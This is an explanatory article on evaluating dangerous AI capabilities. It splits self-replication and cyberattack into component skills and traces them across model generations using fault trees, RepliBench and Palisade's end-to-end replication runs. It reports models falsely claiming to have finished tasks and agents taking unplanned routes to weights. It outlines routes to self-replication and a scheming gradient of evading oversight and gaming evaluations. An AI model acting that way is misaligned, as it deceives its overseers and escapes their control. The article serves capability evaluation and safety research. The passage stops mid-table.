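# Breaking dangerous AI capabilities into component skills and tracing them through earlier models

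## What a precursor skill is and why evaluators look for one

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find unknown software vulnerabilities and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without human direction. OpenAI had not placed any of its earlier models at that level. An evaluator still has to establish what is new in Astra, because a model can reach such a result either by gaining a skill its predecessors lacked or by combining skills they already had.

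A dangerous capability such as completing a network attack is called a composite capability because it needs several distinct skills together. The model has to recognise a weakness, write working code and keep track of its progress, among other things, and each of these is a component skill. The field has no settled name for working out which component skills earlier models already had; "lineage analysis" is a working label.

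If Astra mostly combines old skills, then older models may be closer to the same result than their test scores suggested, and better software around them might be enough to get them there. Anyone can download some of those models. If Astra has a new skill, a test for that skill could give warning about the next model, from OpenAI or any other developer.

### The basic terms

A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, which produces the base model. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and solves tasks, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs that succeed. Developers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints. A researcher who has the whole series of checkpoints can look for when a skill appeared.

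A model that only produces text needs a scaffold to attack even a simulated network. The scaffold is software that passes the model's output to tools, returns the results, stores notes and starts the next step. Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. The public log of changes to Anthropic's safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 admission that some of the company's evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the resulting error was probably small, but when evaluators compare an old model with a new one, even a small error can make an old skill look new.

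A model generation can mean either one of a developer's successive major releases or a group of models from several developers with similar release dates. The choice of definition can affect whether a skill counts as new, because one company's models may gain it a year after another's.

### Three meanings of "precursor"

Writers on AI safety use "precursor" in three senses and often switch between them. In the strict sense, a precursor is a component skill that the composite capability requires. In a looser sense, it is any related skill that appeared in earlier models. In the third sense, it is a test score that helps forecast the composite capability, whether or not the model uses the tested skill when it performs the dangerous task.

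Perplexity is a good example of the third sense. It measures how badly a model predicts a text, and equals *e* raised to the average of −ln *p* over the text's tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8; if the probability is 1/4, the perplexity is 4. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and proposes it, alongside other evaluations, as the basis for capability thresholds that all developers would share. A falling perplexity may well be an early sign of stronger hacking ability, but it does not identify any step of an attack that the model has learned to perform.

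Suppose an evaluator runs four successive models against a simulated network, ten times each. In every run, the first three models lose track of which machines they have already entered, and they never finish. The fourth keeps track in six runs and finishes three of those six. Keeping track of machines now looks like a precursor in the strict sense, since no run succeeded without it. But it first appeared in the same model as the full capability, and its score of zero for three generations gave evaluators no warning. A chemistry exam could show the reverse pattern. Breaking into a network doesn't require chemistry, but if the four models scored 40, 55, 70 and 85 percent on the exam, those scores would track general progress and give evaluators some warning.

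Even the strict claim in this example is fragile. Three successful runs are weak evidence that success without record-keeping is impossible. The first three models may also finish if the evaluator gives them a scaffold that keeps the list of machines for them. Record-keeping would then be necessary only for a model working without that help, so a claim that a skill is a precursor should state the scaffold for which it holds. It also helps to use "precursor" only in the strict sense, and to use "earlier skill" and "predictor" for the other two.

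### "But for" skills and red lines

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, brought the strict sense into proposals for AI policy. They work at Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, and they took the idea from nuclear safety. Engineers there draw event trees, which start from a single fault and branch at each safeguard according to whether it works, to see which chains of events end in an accident. Pistillo and Stix define "precursory capabilities" as "but for" skills, meaning simpler skills without which a certain action is impossible. Their example is a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief must be able to open locks, which takes precision, skill with tools and knowledge of how locks work. The thief must also have more basic abilities, such as seeing or feeling the vault and holding the tools.

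The illustration also shows where the idea is weak. Pistillo and Stix also remark that a thief with locksmithing abilities is more effective than one without, which would make the skill helpful rather than indispensable. A thief with an accomplice inside the bank might not need locksmithing. A list of "but for" skills describes one route to a goal, so an evaluator who finds one of those skills missing has ruled out only that route.

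Pistillo and Stix arrange precursors in zones along a gradient that ends at a red line, a level of risk they consider unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their example is scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with those its developers intended. At the start of the gradient, the model can reason about itself and achieve goals. Further along, it can reason about human oversight of it, then about the need to evade that oversight, and then it can lie about its abilities. In the last zones, it can lie about them under strong oversight and game its evaluations unnoticed. Some of these links hold almost by definition. For example, a model cannot reason about undermining its overseers before it can reason that others are able to affect it. Links between practical skills, such as those in hacking, may not hold and need to be tested. Pistillo and Stix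 offer the scheming sequence as an illustration and say that it is incomplete.

They wanted the zones mainly to get developers to disclose dangerous capabilities earlier. They argued that developers in 2024 shared what they knew too late for anyone else to prepare. OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 14 of that year and published its system card, the public report on the model's safety tests, on August 8. Under their proposal, a developer would tell a government AI safety institute about a precursor as soon as internal tests found it. The institute would guard the information more closely as models moved toward the red line, and would alert its counterparts abroad.

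Pistillo (2025) soon proposed a second use for precursors in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*. Companies would write them into their own safety policies as finer tripwires, meaning test results that oblige the company to act, and standards bodies such as ISO would draw up a common list. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), a summary of both papers, presents the finer tripwires as an answer to criticism that company policies are vague, lack intermediate risk levels and are hard for outsiders to verify.

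### How developers compare models and test for bottlenecks

Developers' usual methods are coarser than this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes them in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The method that requires the fewest resources is the relative capability assessment, which compares a new model with one the developer has already evaluated. The developer can accept the new model if it is broadly less capable than a model that was safe without safeguards, or if it performs about as well as a model that was safe with particular safeguards and the developer applies the same ones. The comparison needs consistent prompting and training data free of the test questions. The evaluator also has to distinguish a model that cannot answer from one that refuses to or deliberately underperforms.

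When a comparison is inconclusive, developers turn to a bottleneck assessment, in which they ask experts which obstacle currently prevents severe harm and then test whether the model removes it. In the Forum's example, novices who want a biological weapon fail mostly because they lack laboratory skill, so developers test whether the model can get them through laboratory protocols. If no identifiable bottleneck remains, evaluators can run a threat simulation, in which novices attempt a simulated version of the core steps with and without the model, and measure the difference. The Forum notes that developers often run these assessments in parallel in practice.

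The first two methods each supply part of a lineage analysis, but neither is a complete one. A relative assessment compares model generations, but usually on broad benchmarks, where scores can rise without showing which component skill changed. The Forum warns that a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may need separate study even in a model with lower benchmark scores. Bottleneck assessments come closer to the strict sense of precursor, but the bottleneck they test is one that a human attacker faces. A model can remove it while lacking many other skills, because the attacker supplies those. Passing a bottleneck test is therefore much stronger evidence of what people could do with the model than of what the model could do alone.

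### Early warning in company policies

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published safety policies set thresholds for whole capabilities. Warning that a model is nearing one of these thresholds comes mostly from a lower threshold or a forecast.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High model needs safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Astra shows how these levels work as a warning system. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking. It immediately tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that fell short of the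 new requirements, 25 days before it confirmed the rating. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, had been rated High. The ratings show roughly when the level changed but not which skill was responsible, because OpenAI defines Critical by finished results, such as working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human intervention.

The April 2025 version of the framework appears to be the latest that OpenAI has published, but the company's practices have since gone beyond it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the framework would change. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to staff use, and another before public release.

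Anthropic has moved away from tests fixed in advance. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy tied defined capability levels to required protections and committed Anthropic to pausing if the protections were not ready. It also called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning well before a model trained at six times the scale could reach a dangerous level. In 2024 Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, keeps a table of thresholds but states that the company cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed one. For automated AI research, Anthropic writes only that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

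Anthropic now counts that same threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic declared the threshold met. The filing based this on expected future models and the company's overall rate of progress, not on anything observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgment uncertain. A forecast like this gives some early warning, but it rests on a trend and doesn't identify which research skills current models still lack.

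### No agreed list of parts

Companies rely on whole capabilities partly because there is no agreed list of the parts. In 2024 Pistillo and Stix collected three developers' breakdowns of autonomy, a model's ability to sustain itself without people. Anthropic listed eight components, OpenAI seven and Google DeepMind two. All three lists included gaining resources and some form of self-copying. Only Anthropic's included deceiving people, while OpenAI's included "problem solving", which is broad enough to be part of almost any capability.

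In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) consider the role of capabilities in a loss of human control too poorly understood to build on, and leave capability composition and thresholds out of their scope. They instead advise governments to concentrate on where a system operates, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. Two of the four authors, Pistillo and Stix, had proposed the zones a year earlier.

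This objection is strong against regulation that would depend on a shared list. It is weaker against the study of a single capability, where an evaluator can publish a list of parts and let others look for gaps. Even then, it is hard to choose the success rate at which a model counts as having a skill. If an old model performs a step in two attempts out of ten and its successor in nine, the skill is new under a 50 percent cut-off, but under a 10 percent cut-off the old model already had it and the successor is just more reliable. Evaluators can avoid most of this problem by reporting the success rates.

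### The questions in order

A lineage analysis has to answer the following questions, and mistakes in the early answers carry through to the later ones.

1. Which component skills does the composite need, and can an evaluator test each one separately? RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself, is one attempt at such a list.
2. Do those skills account for the whole? A model may pass every separate test and still fail to chain the steps together.
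3. Could earlier models perform each part with the same scaffold, the same elicitation and the same token budget, that is, the same allowance of text to read and write in one attempt? For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, this means testing its predecessors on equal terms.
4. Across many models, does any have the composite while lacking a supposed precursor? One well-tested case is enough to refute the claim that the skill is indispensable.
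5. Where a developer has released checkpoints, in what order do the skills appear during training?
6. Did post-training add the skill, or did the base model already have it in a form that was hard to elicit?
7. Which of these answers are out of reach when the developer keeps the training secret?

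## Splitting a dangerous capability into testable parts

An evaluator needs a list of a capability's parts before looking for them in earlier models, and that list depends on how the capability is described. "The model can copy itself" might mean that it can start a second copy on a machine it already has access to, or that it can break into a stranger's server, install itself there and avoid removal for months. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 test in which a fairly small open-weight model managed the easier version in 70 percent of attempts, but that result is very little evidence of whether the model could manage the harder one.

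The work therefore starts with a written statement of the harmful outcome and the assumed conditions. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026), for example, lays out ways a company could lose control of an AI system that does the company's own AI research. It assumes that the company has deployed the system for this work, that the system can take certain detailed actions, though not perfectly or always undetected, and that it is misaligned and inclined to scheme. It covers only pathways that the AI carries out by itself. Because the map assumes these capabilities, the inclusion of a pathway is not evidence that any current model could follow it.

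Next, the evaluator lists the routes to the outcome, preferably from real cases rather than imagination. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) used Google DeepMind's records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real incidents to choose seven types of cyberattack, including phishing and attacks through unknown software flaws. Nobody has such records for AI systems that copy themselves in the wild, so lists of routes to that outcome rest on expert judgment and are more likely to have gaps.

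The evaluator then marks what each route needs and keeps splitting those needs until a test can measure each one.

### Fault trees and attack trees

Engineers set out this kind of analysis as a fault tree. The unwanted outcome goes at the top, and the analyst works backward from it, asking at each point what would have to happen first. The event trees that inspired Pistillo and Stix run forward instead. Branches meet at either an AND gate, which requires all of them to happen, or an OR gate, which requires only one. The items that the analyst does not split further are called leaves.

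A small tree for self-replication could look like this. The outcome is that a new copy of an AI agent runs on a machine that its operators do not control. That takes both of the following:

- The agent gains the use of another machine (M).
- The copy has a working model behind it, which the agent can arrange in either of two ways:
  - It obtains the model's weights, the files that hold the trained parameters (W), and gets them running on the new machine (R).
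  - It copies only its own instructions and notes (F) and connects them to a model that some company hosts online (H).

The whole tree is M ∧ ((W ∧ R) ∨ (F ∧ H)), where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Two minimal combinations of leaves satisfy it, {M, W, R} and {M, F, H}. Engineers call these minimal cut sets because removing any leaf from either one leaves a set that no longer satisfies the tree. A leaf is a precursor in the strict sense only if it belongs to every minimal cut set. Here only M does, since a model that cannot obtain its own weights, for example, can still use the other route.

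In a tree of capabilities, an AND gate lists the skills an outcome needs, but having them all doesn't guarantee the outcome. A model can have the skills M, W and R and still fail to use them one after another. Mechanical faults differ in this respect, because if three faults together are enough to stop a pump, the pump stops whenever all three occur.

An attack tree has the same structure, with an attacker's goal at the top. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, adds more detail to the trees in its *CyScenarioBench*, listing each step's preconditions, the capabilities it requires and the network features it depends on. These details help an evaluator explain a failure, since a model may have the skill for a step but attempt it before the preconditions hold.

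### Splitting by stage, by resource or by general ability

Google DeepMind's framework splits cyberattacks into the seven stages of a standard attack chain, from reconnaissance through exploiting a weakness to acting on the final objective. Rodriguez and colleagues combined breach records with experts' cost estimates to find the stages that hold attackers up, then chose 50 unpublished challenges that test those bottlenecks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model they tested, is long out of date. It solved 11 of the 50, and its success rate varied widely by skill. It scored 40 percent on operational security (mostly avoiding detection), 30 percent on developing malware, 11 percent on gathering information and 6 percent on exploiting vulnerabilities.

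A split by stage shows defenders where in an attack a model would help most. It also showed that existing tests concentrated on exploitation and often neglected reconnaissance, evasion and keeping access. But it is less useful for explaining why a model fails. Gemini's common failures were small syntax errors in long tasks, generic strategies, and loops of minor variations on the same attempt. None of these is specific to one stage. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that the model did best at operational security partly because those challenges needed fewer long sequences of perfect syntax. If they are right, some of the difference in performance between stages came from how much precision the challenges required.

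CyScenarioBench comes closer to a split by general ability. It places models in simulated organisations and measures how well they coordinate steps, choose between branches, respect constraints and recover when their picture of the network is wrong. Some of its tests cover a single skill, others cover one branch of an attack tree, and the largest simulate a whole campaign with several possible paths. The single-skill tests cannot reveal failures between steps. For example, Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, showed technical depth comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on bounded tasks, but solved none of the CyScenarioBench challenges, on which the other three did better. A test of separate stages might have rated all four about the same.

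General abilities are hard to isolate, though. A planning test has to be set in some domain, so a model that fails one about hacking may know too little about networks rather than be bad at planning. Planning and recovery are also useful for almost any long task, so finding them in an older model is weak evidence about hacking in particular. Irregular describes its own measurement of errors that build up over a long operation as coarse.

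Evaluators sometimes rest a safety case on a general ability. According to miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, METR, an independent evaluator, did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person about 2 hours 40 minutes, well short of what it would need to replicate on its own. This kind of argument has the advantage of not needing a complete list of routes, but it does need a believable estimate of how long the shortest route is.

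Splitting a capability by resource means listing what the model has to obtain, such as money, computing power or its own weights. This highlights the points where someone else controls access, which are often where a bank or a cloud company could intervene. It doesn't show which skill is missing when the model fails to get a resource, and it can overlook the possibility that someone gives the model the resource.

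Splitting a capability in only one way is probably not enough to trace skills through model generations. Splitting it by stage or resource is better for finding the component skills to test. Recording general abilities across all the tests helps explain why a model fails at several of those skills at once.

### RepliBench

The fullest published split by resource is *RepliBench*, a set of self-replication tests that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, released in April 2025. *RepliBench* uses a modified fault tree to break replication into four domains, and then into 20 task families with 86 tasks. The tasks run in a sealed-off environment, with simulated outside services, such as payment processors, where possible. Some families have harder and easier variants.

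| Domain | What the model has to do | How leading models did in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Extract its own weights from a controlled environment | Struggled against the more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Get the money or computing power to run copies | Good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency; some success at persuading simulated people to give money; failed the identity check completely |
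| Replicating onto compute | Install and start itself on new machines | Struggled to set up robust deployments from scratch |
| Persistence | Keep its access and avoid coming back under human control | Struggled to maintain access |

The best model, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 above 50 percent in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 when tested on the hardest variants. Pass@10 is a lenient measure. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 7 percent of them has about an even chance of at least one success in ten. This leniency is appropriate for showing that a skill is missing, because a model that succeeds once in ten tries does not lack the skill. It is less appropriate for predicting whether the model could complete a long operation, where it may have only one try at each step.

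UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks scores on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 percent. The leading models were still best at obtaining money and computing power and weaker at installing themselves and keeping access. UK AISI warns that the tasks are simplified, so a model that passes them may fail at the real-world equivalents.

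The average can also hide a missing skill. If a model scores 67 percent on ten evaluations and zero on the eleventh, its average is still about 61 percent. For a claim that the model cannot replicate, the zero is the important number, provided that the eleventh skill is required. A rising average shows that models are generally getting better at the component skills, but it can't show whether they still lack a required one.

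### End-to-end tests in 2026

RepliBench tests the parts separately. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published a test of a longer sequence. With a single prompt, they told an agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server on an isolated network, copy a model onto it and start that model. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. They recorded eight milestones and ran the same test on three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The table shows how many runs reached each of the later milestones, excluding runs in which the model refused.

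| Milestone | Opus 4, May 2025 (36 runs) | Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 (37 runs) | Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 (36 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control of the server | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Found the model files | 35 | 37 | 35 |
| Got the weights onto the server | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the model | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Copy answered requests | 2 | 6 | 29 |

The overall success rate rose from 6 to 16 to 81 percent, but the milestones show that the hacking ability was not new, at least against a target this easy. The overall rate alone would have made the ability to hack and replicate look new. Opus 4 took control of the server every time but usually got stuck moving the weights. Opus 4.5 mostly solved that problem but then usually failed to get a working answer from the model it had started. OpenAI's models also improved late, from no successes with GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 to 33 percent with GPT-5.4.

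The table also shows why evaluators need to test steps separately as well as in full runs. Opus 4 reached the last step only four times and succeeded twice, a higher success rate than Opus 4.5's 6 out of 26. Four runs are far too few to conclude that the older model was better at that step. Starting Opus 4 at the last step, with the earlier steps already done, would have shown whether it was.

Opus 4.6's 81 percent success rate does not show that it has every skill in RepliBench, because the two tests define the full capability differently. The Claude and GPT models copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model stored on the starting machine, so they never had to extract their own. They also did not have to earn money, pass an identity check or keep their access while someone tried to remove them. Each server had one simple weakness and no defences. Some smaller open-weight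 models copied their own weights. One of them, Qwen3.6-27B, spread from its first machine to three more in other countries in 2 hours 41 minutes, with each copy attacking the next target.

In October, Anthropic reported similar experiments with poorly secured household devices. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but struggled with the entire sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some security steps. Passing these easier tests demonstrates a smaller capability than replication in the wild. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* reports that, in a test of one part alone, a 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of nine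 types of hardware. Anthropic said that no fully autonomous replicator yet existed, but that small models could be capable of replicating by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

### What a missing part rules out

Based on its tests and its model of replication, UK AISI concludes that "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate." It does not claim that a model that passes every task can replicate, and the later results for GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's small models support that caution.

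In what safety researchers call an inability argument, a developer shows that a model lacks something the harm requires and concludes that the model cannot cause the harm. The logic is valid, but the conclusion can be wrong if the harm doesn't require that part or if the model does have it.

A part may not be required, because the tree may be missing an OR branch for another route to the same capability. An essay published on the Alignment Forum in early 2026, *personality self replicators*, described agents like those built with OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Such an agent is defined by a few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes and runs on a model hosted elsewhere. To copy itself, it has to move those files to another server and start the scaffold there. The weights that the Claude models copied in the Palisade test take up about 119 gigabytes, more than two million times as much.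 An evaluator whose tree included only copying the weights could show conclusively that a model cannot extract them, and still be wrong to conclude that an agent running on that model cannot spread.

RepliBench includes this route under the label "API only", as the essay's author later acknowledged. Whether it belongs in a tree depends on the outcome at the top. An agent that relies on a hosted model stops working if the provider cuts it off and it can't find another, and the essay describes such agents as much less dangerous than models that carry their own weights. An evaluator could reasonably leave out agents that depend on a commercial provider if the outcome is "copies that no company can switch off", but would have to include them if it is "copies that spread without permission".

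People can also supply a missing part. The identity check stopped every model in early 2025, but UK AISI described it as a barrier for models without human helpers. Someone the agent has paid or persuaded could pass the check in a few minutes. In the small tree above, even M, the one leaf common to both routes, stops being a precursor if a sympathiser lends the agent a server. Apollo Research considers only pathways that the AI carries out alone. This restriction makes the map manageable, but it also means that conclusions drawn from the map don't cover an AI with human accomplices.

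Tools have the same effect. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that models without special training in cybersecurity could succeed in multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines once they had a suitable toolkit. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes an experiment with a self-spreading agent that found weaknesses about 80 percent of the time, exploited them 53 percent of the time and then copied itself 88 percent of the time, so it completed all three steps about 37 percent of the time. The agent had ready-made tools for the copying step, so the 88 percent measures the model and the tools together.

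A model can also fail a test of a skill it has. UK AISI saw models report that they had finished a task when they had done nothing, refuse after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skip subtasks that seemed unethical. When Palisade's runs failed after the agent had handed the copying over to a second agent, the usual cause was a full context window or a transfer that timed out. Air and colleagues do not count these failures as limits of capability. Evaluators can conclude from a failed test that a skill is missing only after they have read the transcripts and ruled out such causes.

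A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability should therefore state which part the model can't do, how testers tried to elicit it, which routes they considered, and what help from people and tools they assumed was unavailable. It should also have an expiry date. When UK AISI published the identity-check result, it already expected later models to do much better, because image generation had improved since the tests.

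### How finely to split

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) splits self-replication into two scales, one for making a working copy and one for the copy's persistence across different computing environments. Two scales are enough to rank models but too coarse to trace skills, because a low score on copying could reflect failure at any of the steps where the Claude models got stuck. If the parts are very small, however, nearly every model passes nearly every test, and the remaining difficulty is in combining the parts, which no test of a single part measures.

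Evaluators can reasonably stop splitting a capability once they can start the model at each part, with the earlier steps already done, and score that part on its own. Splitting a part further is worthwhile if two models fail it for visibly different reasons. For instance, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 both usually failed to produce a working copy, and only the finer milestones showed that they failed at different points.

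Overlapping parts are a sign that the split needs more work. In Google DeepMind's results, the vulnerability exploitation category includes developing exploits, while the malware development category includes writing exploitation programs. Gemini scored 6 percent in one and 30 percent in the other, so its skill at writing exploits looks very poor or moderate depending on which category a challenge was put in. Overlap also makes one weakness count twice, so an evaluator may report two missing skills when only one is missing.

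A part that no model can fail is also a warning sign. The Qwen and Claude models in the Palisade experiment found the target application in 96 to 100 percent of the runs they did not refuse, but the prompt had given them its address. The milestone measured almost nothing, and it replaced a much harder skill, finding vulnerable machines with suitable processors on the open internet. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory. An evaluator should be slower to drop a part that all current models pass because they have the skill, since it still helps to date the skill if the oldest model in the comparison fails it.

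The clearest warning is when an agent succeeds without completing a "required" part. In one set of 114 Palisade runs, against a different server, the list of milestones placed a remote login before full control of the machine. The agent logged in during 90 runs but gained full control in 107, which gives the step from login to full control a success rate of 119 percent. The server's weakness let the agent run commands directly, so it did not need to log in. In other runs, agents that were supposed to copy the weights from the starting machine downloaded them from a public website instead, although nobody had suggested it. In such cases, the evaluator should add the new route under an OR gate and withdraw any inability claim that depended on the skipped part.

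## How component skills combine, and when they fail to

An evaluator who has a success rate for each component skill can multiply the rates to estimate the success rate for the whole task, as with the 37 percent for Clark's self-spreading agent. The accuracy of this estimate depends on where the rates come from, and it can be off by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

### The product rule

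The chance that two steps both succeed is the chance that the first succeeds, times the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did. For a longer chain:

P(whole) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given". The equation holds without any assumptions. In the Palisade experiment, for example, multiplying Opus 4's rates from each milestone to the next gives exactly its overall success rate of 2 in 36 runs, because each rate is calculated only from the runs that reached the earlier milestone.

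When an evaluator tests the steps separately, they measure P(2), the success rate on step 2 from a prepared start. They then have to assume that this equals P(2 | 1), the success rate on step 2 after success on step 1, and more generally that success or failure at one step doesn't change the odds at any other. If the steps are independent in this sense, the chance of completing the whole task is the product of the separately measured rates, or *p* to the power *n* if all *n* steps have the same rate *p*.

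For a task of 32 steps, the rule gives these figures:

| Success rate per step | Success rate on the whole task | Expected successes in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.6% | 0.06 |
| 90% | 3% | 0.3 |
| 95% | 19% | 1.9 |
| 98% | 52% | 5.2 |

If a task has 32 steps that must all succeed, and a model has the same independent chance of success at each, it needs about 97.9 percent per step for an even chance of finishing and 99.7 percent to finish nine times in ten. A small gain per step matters far more when the success rate is already high. Going from 80 to 81 percent per step adds 0.04 percentage points to the chance of finishing, while going from 98 to 99 percent adds 20.

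### Why steady progress can look like a sudden new ability

Suppose the five rows of the table are five successive models, and an evaluator runs each one on the task ten times. The first three will probably never finish, the fourth will finish about twice and the fifth about five times. The fourth model has no skill that the first one lacked, and its success rate on each step rose by five percentage points, just as the second's and third's had. But an evaluator who looked only at the number of completed runs would conclude that the capability first appeared in the fourth model.

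Researchers argued about effects like this in 2022 and 2023, under the name "emergent abilities". Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which language models did poorly until they reached a certain size and then improved abruptly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the scoring, since an all-or-nothing score can make smooth progress look abrupt. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, said it was generally accepted that performance on most tasks improves gradually, and preferred the term "slow emergence". Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, still called the origins of emergent behaviour debated.

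For a lineage analysis, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. An all-or-nothing score is right for someone defending a network, who cares whether the attack succeeds, and the jump in that score is real. But the score predicts the jump poorly, because it stays near zero while the component skills improve.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, observed both smooth and sudden progress in a single small image-generating model. They trained it on pictures of simple figures that varied in shape, colour and size, left out some combinations, and then asked for the missing ones. The hardest request was for a small blue triangle, which differed from the nearest training pictures in two properties. Progress looked smooth when they added the scores for the three properties, but when they multiplied the scores, so that a picture had to be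 right in all three respects, the ability appeared suddenly, around the fortieth pass through the training data. Colour held the ability back because the model learned to change it last.

### Two theories of how combinations arrive

From this experiment Okawa and colleagues built a toy model of learning. A composite needs *n* parts, and at each training step the learner has a probability *p* of acquiring any given part it still lacks. The chance of missing a part *t* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*t*, so the chance of having it by time *t* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*. The chance of having all *n* parts is then

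(1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*

With *p* at 5 percent, the learner has a 76 percent chance of having any given part after 28 steps, but only an 11 percent chance of having all the parts of an eight-part composite. After 50 steps, those chances are 92 and 53 percent. The number of steps needed grows more slowly than the number of parts. The learner has an even chance of having all the parts after 14 steps for one part, 49 for eight, 75 for 32 and 89 for 64.

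This formula describes whether a skill has been learned, whereas the product rule describes how often learned skills work. The formula assumes that every part is equally easy to learn, that the learner acquires the parts independently, and that it never forgets one. The first assumption did not hold in the experiment, because the learner acquired colour later than the other parts. The formula also assumes that the learner gains the composite skill as soon as it has the last part, so it can't describe a model that has all the parts but can't combine them.

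Okawa and colleagues found something close to that case in another experiment, where the training pictures included every shape, colour and size, but in an unhelpful arrangement. The model drew small triangles when asked for small circles, and extra training on the missing cases didn't fix the error. They caution against applying results from such small systems directly to large ones.

Arora and Goyal model text as pieces, from a paragraph to a few pages long, that each take *k* skills to understand. The skills are drawn at random from a very large set. They define a model's competence on a skill as its success rate on multiple-choice questions about pieces that need that skill, and its competence on a pair of skills as its success rate for pieces that need both. They assume that mistakes on these questions closely track the model's avoidable prediction error, which is the part that does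 not come from the unpredictability of language itself. Under published scaling laws, a tenfold increase in both model size and training data cuts this error roughly in half.

Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose a model makes mistakes on some fraction θ of the text pieces. Because skills are scattered across pieces at random, the mistakes cannot pile up on too many skills at once. This yields a guarantee of the form "at least 80 percent of skills have a competence of at least 84 percent".
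2. After a tenfold scale-up, the model makes mistakes on only θ/2 of the pieces.
3. Now join the pieces in twos. A joined piece contains a mistake if either half does, so the fraction with mistakes is at most θ again.
4. Each joined piece needs 2*k* random skills, which can be regrouped as *k* random pairs.
5. Pairs of skills are now related to joined pieces exactly as single skills were to single pieces, with the same fraction of mistakes, so the same guarantee holds for pairs.

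A tenfold scale-up thus raises guaranteed competence on pairs of skills to the earlier level for single skills, and another tenfold scale-up does the same for groups of four. Most of these combinations can't have been in the training data. In Arora and Goyal's example, 10,000 skills form around 10³² groups of eight, but the training text has only 10¹³ tokens.

Arora and Goyal's result makes it less surprising when a larger model combines skills that its predecessor could use only one at a time, but it is a weak basis for claims about any particular combination. The result is a lower bound for most skills on text like the training data, and Arora and Goyal say that many combinations may never be learned. Attacking a network also requires specific skills in a specific order over a long stretch of work, which is a different problem from understanding a paragraph that happens to draw on several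 skills.

### What breaks the product rule

The rule fails in four common situations. The table gives an invented example of each for a 32-step task. The middle column shows what an evaluator would predict from the average score after testing each step separately.

| Situation | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
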